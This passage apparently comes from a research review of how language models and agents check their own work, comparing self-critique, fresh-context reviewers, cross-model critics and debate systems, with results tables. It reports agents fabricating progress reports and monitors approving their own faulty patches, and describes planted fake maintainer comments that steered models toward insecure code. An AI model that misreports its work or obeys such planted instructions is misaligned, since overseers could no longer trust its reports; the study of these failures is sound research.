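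The accounts disagree on which model fixed another weakness, a tendency to rush the work as the context filled up. Rajasekaran says that Opus 4.5 largely removed it, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the same history, but Prabaker attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6. This small discrepancy shows how informal the observations are.

### Anthropic's advice on newer models

Anthropic has since given opposite advice for two newer models. Its guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends removing instructions to verify work, including those that call for a subagent, and any separate verification steps left over from older harnesses. Opus 5 checks its work anyway, and removing the extra checks saves tokens "with no loss in quality". *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to a model for work that would take a person hours, days or weeks, recommends regular checks by subagents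 on long runs. It says that verifiers in a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique".

Task length could explain the difference, which would fit Rajasekaran's account. But neither guide gives figures for these claims, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns developers to retest any technique measured on one model before using it with another. A newer model alone is therefore not enough reason to drop an evaluator.

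Anthropic also sells a separate evaluator as a product feature, described in its *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The developer writes a list of criteria, and a grader in a fresh context checks the agent's output against them. Inventive HQ reports that in Anthropic's internal tests the feature raised the success rate by up to 10 points over ordinary repeated prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That pattern supports the idea of a boundary, but the comparison doesn't separate the grader's effect from that of the written criteria or the extra attempts.

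The Fable 5 guide includes an instruction for the agent to check each claim about its progress against a tool result from the same session, and to state openly what it hasn't verified. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A self-audit can therefore make an agent's reports more trustworthy, at least when it has tool results to check them against.

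### Using a self-critique to decide when to debate

Rajasekaran's rule requires a developer to know in advance which tasks are too hard for one agent. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) makes this decision automatically for each question. It begins with one agent and starts a three-agent debate only when that agent's answer looks both doubtful and fixable.

The agent, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, first gives an answer and its reasoning. It must then argue for a plausible alternative, choose a final answer and state its confidence in each side. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability scores. A small neural network combines these with the stated confidence to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.7, the system runs the debate. Otherwise, it keeps the first answer.

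Fan and colleagues trained the network on two sets of questions with known answers, then tested it on six others. The table shows accuracy on the three text-only sets, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. MedQA contains medical exam questions, MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K is the set of grade-school maths problems used earlier.

| Questions | One answer | Vote among five | iMAD | Debate every time |
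|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% (653) | 77.3% (3,482) | 82.0% (1,300) | 81.9% (4,034) |
| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 88.2% (3,772) | 89.2% (1,010) | 89.5% (3,348) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 74.5% (3,622) | 84.8% (1,025) | 76.4% (3,446) |

The paper reports a token saving of up to 92% and an accuracy gain of up to 13.5 points, but the two figures come from different comparisons. The 92% is relative to GroupDebate, a five-agent system that uses more tokens than ordinary debate. Compared with ordinary debate, iMAD saved about 68% on MedQA. The 13.5 points are the gain over a single answer on GSM8K, where the single agent did surprisingly badly. A much smaller Qwen model scored 88.7% on similar problems in Mirzaei's tests. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short, so the gain could be smaller with a normal limit.

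Most of iMAD's advantage over constant debate on GSM8K came from not debating answers that were already right. Debating every question would have changed 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 14.0% from right to wrong. With iMAD, those figures were 16.2% and 2.7%. On MMLU, where wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident, iMAD skipped about as many useful debates as it triggered, and constant debate did slightly better.

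The published counts also show how well the system detects errors. On GSM8K, it sent 66% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones to debate. On MedQA, it sent 35% and 7%. The answers it kept without a debate were more accurate than first answers overall, at 88% compared with 71% on GSM8K and 82% compared with 77% on MedQA. The agent's stated confidence would not have been enough to detect errors, because wrong answers often received scores as high as right ones. The system relied on a separate classifier that had learned from labelled examples which kinds of self-critique tend to accompany mistakes.

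## Why models approve their own work

iMAD needed a separate classifier because its agent was often as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones. Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2023, when Huang and colleagues tested what they called intrinsic self-correction. A model answered a question, reviewed its own answer and then answered again, with no outside help. Earlier papers had reported large gains from such reviews, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on grade-school maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score slipped to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one review cut the score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

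Those falls must come from right answers that the model rejected and then spoiled, not from bad answers that it approved. The review prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which assumes that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings with Llama-2. After one review, its maths score fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the wording. They concluded that models could not properly judge their own reasoning. A model that judges poorly can approve wrong answers as well as reject right ones.

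Later results are mixed. In *SIEVE*, Kim gave six small models from 2026 a simple self-check on the same kind of maths problems. None of their scores improved, and one fell by 15.5 points. But in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that a review raised Gemma 3 27B's score on trivia questions from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always gave its most likely answer, so the gain can't come from random variation in sampling a second answer.

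Gemma was still very lenient, approving 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A right answer was therefore 1.44 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. In the first section's arithmetic, this ratio was 2.25 for the useful critic and 1.04 for the self-certifying check. About 82% of the answers Gemma approved were right, not much better than the 75.5% for all its answers.

### The same error in two places

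A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tests which is true by placing the same error in two different places. In one condition, Tsui writes a wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. In the other, the same words appear in the user's message and the model starts a new reply. In the published example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. The model ended its own reply without comment, but corrected the user at once and suggested a calculator.

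Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. On trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 42.7% of the errors in its own reply and 99.7% of those in a user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

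The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. It shrank by 89.3% when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The table gives the average accuracy on each of the three question sets.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
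| Grade-school maths, planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The two conditions differ in where the text appears in the conversation as well as in who wrote it, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two. A user's message calls for a response, but a model can stop after giving its own answer, so part of the blind spot is probably a failure to start checking. A single-agent routine that tells the agent to review its draft prompts it to check, so the blind spot may be much smaller there.

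The models hadn't made these errors themselves, either. Tsui also collected actual mistakes by three small models and put them in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could therefore catch at least that share of their own errors, and possibly more. But the figures suggest that for a small model's actual mistakes, lack of knowledge is a bigger problem than where the text appears.

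Models trained to reason at length had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 64.5% figure applies to an older kind of model. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical account in which the blind spot appears exactly when errors fail to shrink as the model keeps writing. However, they acknowledge that their condition for "Wait" to work is vacuous in those cases.

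### Can a prompt do what "Wait" does?

The effect of "Wait" is probably the best reason to hope that an optimiser could write an effective self-audit. The models were able to fix most of the planted errors, and adding one word was enough to make them do it. But Tsui inserted the word directly after a known error, while an optimised prompt is written before any draft exists. Such a prompt could tell the agent to write "Wait" after every draft and work through the problem again, which may well help, but Tsui did not test this.

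A more serious gap in the evidence is that every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the results show how often "Wait" corrects a wrong answer but not how often it makes a right answer wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured both effects with a similar intervention. Four small open models solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each faulty solution.

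At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%, and it distinguished wrong steps from right ones barely better than chance. Theron then replaced the stated confidence with 10% and let the model continue. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this raised the share of faulty solutions that ended in the right answer by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When Theron inserted the same low confidence after correct steps, final accuracy dropped by up to 22.8 points.

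If a prompt casts doubt on every draft and the generator is right 75% of the time, the largest gain and largest loss that Theron reports would change accuracy by 0.25 × 22.5 − 0.75 × 22.8, a loss of about 11 points. This is only an illustration, because the two extremes may come from different models. An instruction to doubt can make a model reconsider its drafts, but the model still has to work out which ones need reconsidering.

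### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

Tsui and Theron measured whether models recover from errors. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the verdicts themselves. They had models write patches for bugs in open-source Python projects, then rate how correct each patch was on a scale of 0 to 10 without running it. They asked for the rating in three ways:

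- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- Previous turn: the model writes the patch in one reply, the user asks for a rating, and the model gives it in the next reply.
- Fresh context: the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model wrote it.

The project's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings matched those results using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1. If a model just added a point to the rating of everything it had written, the order and the AUROC would stay the same.

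When GPT-5 rated patches it had written itself, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same turn. Given one faulty patch and one working patch, it therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn. The bias raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones.

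Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation made it look as if Sonnet 4 had written them. (This follows the plot's caption, but another sentence in the paper could mean that Sonnet 4 was the rater in every case.) In comparisons across more models, ratings also rose most when a model judged patches it had actually written.

A developer testing a self-audit before using it might collect patches from another model, paste each into the agent's side of a conversation and ask the agent for a rating. The audit would seem to work almost perfectly in this test but do worse on the agent's own fresh work. An optimiser that tuned the audit on these patches would have the same problem.

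An AUROC of 0.99 from reading alone is surprisingly high, given that the coding agents Luo and colleagues studied could run their solutions and still missed 39% of the wrong ones. Khullar and colleagues' faulty patches must have been unusually easy to recognise, so the effect may differ in size on other work. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test the long, many-turn sessions in which coding agents usually work.

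In a related experiment, the researchers planted code comments disguised as a maintainer's notes calling for insecure methods. They kept only the patches that followed the comments, so every approval was a false acceptance. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own.

Simply naming the author had little effect. In a fresh context, a model's average rating of the insecure patches usually differed by less than half a point out of 10 between prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Section 4b*, telling the model that Claude had written a transcript also had little effect, moving its rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

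Such labels can affect models' answers in other settings, though. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with counterarguments to their answers. When the prompt described a counterargument as the model's own earlier reasoning, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average.

Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias in favour of its own code. A routine that tells the agent to think harder about its draft may therefore not reduce this bias.

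### Choosing among eight answers

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models write eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems and then choose one. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so marking is exact. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it had a right answer among its eight but chose a wrong one.

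Its choices still recovered 36% of the possible gain from writing eight answers, according to Jain. If that gain is measured from the average accuracy of a single answer, a single answer was right about 35% of the time, and choosing added 7 of a possible 20 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%. The 47 problems are also a generous standard, because an answer with faulty working counts as right if its final number is right, and a careful examiner might well not choose such an answer.

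Majority voting didn't close the gap, because the eight answers often varied widely. How the model is asked does seem to matter. *V1* (2026) found that models were up to 10% better at choosing among their own answers when they compared them in pairs than when they scored each one alone.

Jain argues that the gap widens as models get better at generating answers, but this is a guess based on only two models. The tests of outside verifiers are just as limited. A stronger model from another family improved the selection by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse (two problems).

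Choosing an answer is also a different task from approving one. A model that has to pick one of eight answers cannot reject them all, even though all eight were wrong on 39 of the 86 problems. Someone who relies on the system's approval needs to know when none of the answers is correct.

### Errors the model can't see

These results could have four causes. The generator and the critic may lack the same knowledge, the draft may anchor the critic's verdict, the model may prefer text that looks familiar, and training may have rewarded confident answers. Better instructions could probably remove much of the effect of training and some of the anchoring. They can do much less about the preference for familiar text and the missing knowledge, unless they require the agent to get new evidence.

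The simplest reason is that the model lacks the correct information. In the earlier example, the model that had learned the wrong date for Ali Qushji's death usually approved that date when it acted as a critic too.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured something close to this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model checked answers in a fresh context that did not show who had written them. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model would approve an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was its own, even after adjustment for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that approves half of other models' errors would therefore approve between 70% and 90% of its own.

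The models reached these verdicts with no conversation or author's name to influence them. Jin and colleagues then had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer matched it or was compatible with it. After five rounds of checking and revising, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initial errors, depending on the set of questions.

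Some errors are hard for any model to catch, so a model that misses them in its own work can appear to favour itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check solutions to very hard maths problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in other models'. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so at least part of the difficulty lay in the errors themselves. In Kim's tests, likewise, a stronger outside verifier approved up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model.

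This problem may be even worse in stronger models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger model did, and suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper.

An instruction can't supply a fact that the model lacks, but it can tell the agent to look the fact up or run the code, and it can ask a narrower question. Jin and colleagues tested narrower questions on answers that a model had approved, using the same model throughout. When the model solved a problem again and got a different answer, they asked it for the one visible detail that would decide between the two answers, without showing it either one. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong approvals and 12.1% of the right ones. In all, it caught 2,809 errors and rejected 1,064 right answers.

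### Anchoring and familiar text

In a fresh context, GPT-5 could tell its working patches from its faulty ones almost perfectly, so ignorance can't explain how it rated them just after writing them. Only the conversation differed, so something about having just written the patch must have influenced the rating. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment bias, the human tendency to stick with a course of action because one has already chosen it, but they don't settle on a mechanism.

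Tsui found evidence of one possible mechanism in two small models. The models' internal activations differed depending on whether an error was in their own reply or in the user's message, and this difference was similar across all three sets of questions. Tsui then subtracted the difference from a Llama model's activations while it processed an error in its own reply. The model's accuracy on the planted maths errors rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error came from a user.

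A prompt can't edit activations directly. But "Wait" improved correction while barely changing them along this direction, so there seems to be more than one way to get a model to reconsider, and an instruction might use one of them. Moving the draft to a new conversation is the more obvious remedy. *Cross-Context Review* predicts that this will avoid the blind spot but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. The next section covers tests of reviewing in a new session.

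Familiarity is a different kind of bias, because it can persist when a model reviews its text in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words they could easily predict. A model's own writing naturally has low perplexity. So a model may score its own fluent but wrong proof higher than another model would, even when neither is told who wrote it.

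Familiarity could explain part of the own-error effect in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but the models also repeated wrong answers without seeing them, which points more to ignorance. A cleaner test would have another model rewrite each wrong answer in its own words, keeping the mistake. If the original model then rejected more of them, familiarity would be the likely reason. Asking a model to ignore how natural a text sounds probably won't help much, but asking it to run a test gives it a result that doesn't depend on the wording.

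### Habits learned in training

Tsui blames the blind spot mainly on training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the data rarely includes answers that go wrong and then recover. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in several training sets. The typical example contained none in the ordinary sets, but 30 in one large set of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

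Further training supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those reasoning sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet accuracy on maths errors in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering. However, part of the 76.0% reduction came from a fall in accuracy on the same errors in a user's message, from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also narrowed the gap between the two.

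Luo and colleagues trained coding agents in a similar way. A small model wrote a draft, and a stronger model took over to check and repair it. The small model then learned only from the stronger model's part. Success rates on Terminal-Bench rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, depending on the small model. These gains were 4.5 to 8.6 points larger than those from examples written entirely by the stronger model, presumably because the repaired examples began with the kind of mistakes the small models make.

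Training a model to give better answers doesn't seem to be enough to make it good at checking them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe models that generate solutions well but check them poorly. DeepSeek also saw a model approve its own faulty proofs, as a later section explains.

Instructions can help most when a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones reasonably well but approves answers too readily, as Gemma does with trivia questions. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from its leniency. The standard model for such measurements represents the evidence for right and wrong answers as two bell curves of equal width, and the centres of Gemma's curves were 1.67 standard deviations apart. Gemma's leniency determines how much evidence it requires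 before approving an answer.

If a new instruction moved only that line, so that Gemma approved 90% of its right answers instead of 98%, Gemma would approve about 35% of its wrong answers instead of 68%. An approved answer would then be right 89% of the time, up from 82%, without any new knowledge. These rates are slightly better than those of the useful critic in the first section, so a model that approves its own work may sometimes need little more than a stricter standard.

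An optimiser could search for such an instruction, but only if its metric counts false acceptances, which GEPA's metrics in the earlier experiments did not. The calculation also assumes that stricter wording doesn't worsen the model's judgement, and Llama-2's results in 2023 show that a review prompt can easily make a model discard right answers. A stricter standard also can't fix GPT-5's same-turn ratings, because they ranked the patches less accurately.

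It is also unclear how much more a better prompt could get a model to report. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activations from just after it gave an answer. For wrong answers, the classifier predicted whether Gemma would later approve them with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from Gemma's stated confidence and other visible signals. The classifier was predicting Gemma's verdict, so this result doesn't show that Gemma knew about the errors it approved. The classifier also weakly predicted which of Gemma's revisions to wrong answers would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.614. The visible signals couldn't predict this at all.

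## What makes a separate critic worth having

In Khullar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 ranked its own patches far more accurately in a new conversation than straight after writing them, so a critic's main advantage may be its fresh context. But critics often run on a different model too, which may be more or less capable than the generator. It matters which of these differences produces the benefit, because a new session costs almost nothing, while a second model may mean paying another supplier, and a more capable model could have done the original work.

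### A new session for the same model

*Cross-Context Review* tested the simplest change. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Separate sessions of the same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a calendar function count Saturdays as business days, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. Claude then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

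| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. If a text has five planted errors and a reviewer lists four problems, two of them planted, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. A real fault that nobody planted counts as a false alarm, so the precision figures are probably too low.

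The first version of the paper claimed a significant advantage for the new session over all three alternatives. The revised version withdraws the claim for two of them, including the single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The original tests used only the first of three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. The revision also drops one run of the same-session review because its findings may not be the model's real output. 92% of them appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the same-session average rises from 24.5% to 27.1%.

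The new session still scores higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but even this comparison is uneven. The prompt for the second review instructs Claude to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, which alone would lower the score if it covers only the second list of findings. Claude also often reviewed in English in a new session and in Korean otherwise. The matching program looks for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted findings from the new sessions. With only 30 pieces of work and scores that vary this much between runs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from a fresh context.

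### More reviews by the same model

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) added more rounds to the new-session review, using the same 30 pieces. It cites the original result as established, with the old same-session figure of 24.6% and p = 0.008, but its own experiment doesn't depend on that result.

A single review had an F1 of 37.6%. This is higher than 28.6% because the matching program handled Korean word endings better. When the reviewer could question another session acting as the author and then review again, F1 fell to 30.3%. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but there were 62% more false alarms. Some reviewers also started criticising the author's answers instead of the work. Combining two independent reviews from new sessions gave the lowest F1, 26.3%.

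Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts a repeated finding against precision. If each distinct finding is counted only once, F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of distinct findings and the five planted errors. The published averages then give an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two unconnected ones, so a second review still lowers F1, but by roughly half as much as under the original scoring.

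The more useful result is that the second review added little. In the unconnected pair, the first review caught 2.67 of the five errors on average, and the second added 0.43. If the second had caught the remaining 2.33 errors at its overall rate of 0.53, it would have added about 1.23. Claude therefore tended to miss the same errors twice, even with nothing from the first review in its context.

### A different model

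In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every piece with and without the original request. With the earlier Claude reviews, this made ten conditions and 900 sessions.

None of the outside models was reliably better than Claude on its own. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.8% and 29.0%, and Flash scored 24.0% and 27.0%.

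Adding a second model's review helped more than replacing the first model's review with it. One Claude review matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one GPT-5.4 review with the same prompt matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they covered 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together covered only 64, or 42.7% (p = 0.006).

This comparison favours the mixed pair because Claude's other two runs matched only 37 and 29 errors, making either a much weaker partner than GPT-5.4. Two GPT-5.4 reviews covered 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair covered 82, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

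Song's results suggest that changing the model changes which errors a reviewer finds. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 52% for two new-session Claude reviews and 60% for a new-session and a same-session Claude review, so clearing the conversation didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found. It was 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% between Claude and Flash, though part of the drop for Flash may come from Flash finding fewer errors.

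The results also depended on the kind of work. On tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude, and GPT-5.4 reached 42.1% compared with 24.5% for Claude in a new session. On code, Claude in a new session scored higher, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. By a keyword count, 136 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data.

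In this study, the case for a second model is strongest when that model is capable, when it adds to the first review instead of replacing it, and when the work being reviewed is a document. Song did not test the differences between kinds of work for significance.

### Checking within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger set of 37 models on nine kinds of task, from Sudoku to science questions. The models solved problems and checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Each checker received only the problem and the proposed answer, not the solver's conversation.

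Lu and colleagues' measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. For the useful critic in the first section, 84% of approved answers are right and the solver's accuracy is 70%, so the gain is 14 percentage points. Verifier gain predicts what happens when a solver keeps trying until the critic approves an answer, which they confirmed on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts.

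Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when the two models came from different families. Checkers approved more wrong answers when the solver's answers were more like their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check while solving. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

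The comparison is partly unfair to self-checking, because a strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than those of the weaker models it checks from other families. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the useful critic adds 14 points when the generator is right 70% of the time and 2.7 points when it is right 95% of the time. The difference in room for improvement doesn't explain why similar models approve more wrong answers, though strong models' mistakes may also be harder for anyone to spot.

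### A more capable reviewer

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, changed only the reviewer. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer received the same 100 solutions and accepted or rejected each one. After a rejection, Flash-Lite revised its solution once, using the critique.

The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, a mid-tier model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Tanveer sorted rejections by what happened next:

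- Repair: a wrong answer became right.
- Damage: a right answer became wrong.
- Ignored critique: the answer stayed the same.
- Miscorrection: a wrong answer became a different wrong answer.

| | Flash-Lite reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
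| Ignored critiques | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The mid-tier reviewer raised accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.0005). The 6-point gain from self-review could be chance, and so could the difference between the two gains. Llama doubled the number of tokens but changed none of the 100 answers.

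Flash-Lite caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected a third of its correct answers. This is the opposite of the leniency described in the previous section, and the setup may explain it. The model was prompted for a verdict and a critique in a separate call, so it couldn't see its original conversation or easily skip the check.

Tanveer recommends choosing a reviewer that is usually right when it rejects something, which makes sense if the aim is to improve the answers. If the aim is to know which first answers to trust, self-review does better on the same counts. Flash-Lite approved 41 of its own answers, and 34 of them (83%) were right. Of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b approved, 51 (71%) were right. Of those Llama approved, 53% were right, about the same as for unreviewed answers. In the first section's terms, Flash-Lite was 4.5 times as likely to approve a right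 answer as a wrong one, compared with 2.2 times for gpt-oss-20b. A rate limit cut off 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and Tanveer counted these as approvals, so its verdicts may be better than these figures suggest.

The experiment can't show whether capability or model family made gpt-oss-20b the better reviewer, because both changed at once. It also used more than five times as many tokens as a single answer, and Tanveer didn't test how well a majority vote would perform with the same number of tokens.

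### Why self-review can look safe

Self-review spoiled only three of the 52 right answers, because Flash-Lite seldom acted on its mistaken critiques. It rejected 18 right answers but gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it acted on the critique and the answer became wrong.

Flash-Lite correctly answered 17 on one problem. Its review then used an irrelevant theorem about triangles to justify a smaller count, and the revision changed the answer to 7. If every false rejection had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the nine repairs had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 52 − 18 + 9 = 43%, compared with 52% without review.

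A low damage rate can therefore come from a reviser that ignores comments as well as from a good reviewer. If an optimiser later improves the reviser, for example by adding an instruction to address every comment, the same reviewer might cause damage that earlier tests didn't show. Llama caused no damage because it approved 98 of the 100 answers, and a self-audit that approves everything would also cause none.

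Good critiques can also fail to change a pipeline's answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared a pipeline that has a dedicated reviewer with an open discussion among agents. The reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. The pipeline was still less accurate, because correct warnings were less likely to change the answer it carried forward.

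Even when a model acts on a correct warning, it often produces another wrong answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that this happened in 53% to 94% of cases in tests of debate and self-correction on four sets of problems. A critic's benefit is limited by the generator's ability to use its warnings, which a developer can't measure by testing the critic alone.

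### When a weak critic is enough

Llama's failure suggests that a critic has to be reasonably capable, but Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found that its size made little difference. They separately varied the sizes of the generator, critic and reviser, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On a meeting-planning task, changing the critic moved the score by at most 9 points, while changing the reviser moved it by 32. On a task of speeding up programs, the figures were 4 points for the critic and 50 for the reviser.

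Even the smallest critic raised average scores by about 4 to 11 points over pipelines in which the reviser worked without feedback. In one example, the small critic flagged that a plan gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75. The 32-billion-parameter critic also flagged this error and found that Nancy's meeting fell partly outside her available hours.

These pipelines always revise the draft, so a critic can help just by drawing attention to one requirement, and a strong reviser can find the rest. Tanveer's pipeline revises a draft only after a rejection, and Llama almost never rejected anything. Comparing a meeting's length with a requirement is also far easier than finding the flaw in an olympiad solution. A weak critic may therefore be good enough to draw attention to a requirement but not to decide whether work is finished.

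*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports a small gain on hard maths too. When a model that solved 40% of AIME problems by itself acted as critic, a stronger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

At the other extreme, if a critic is much better than the generator, it may make more sense to use the critic as the generator. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Claude Opus 4.7's reviews raised the share of Codex GPT-5.5's programs that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%, fixing 26 and breaking 5. But Claude alone scored 91.4% and cost $0.23 per task, compared with $0.44 for the pair. Codex also improved its own drafts, to 84.5%, so a different model wasn't needed for much of the gain. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13.

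### How often models make the same mistakes

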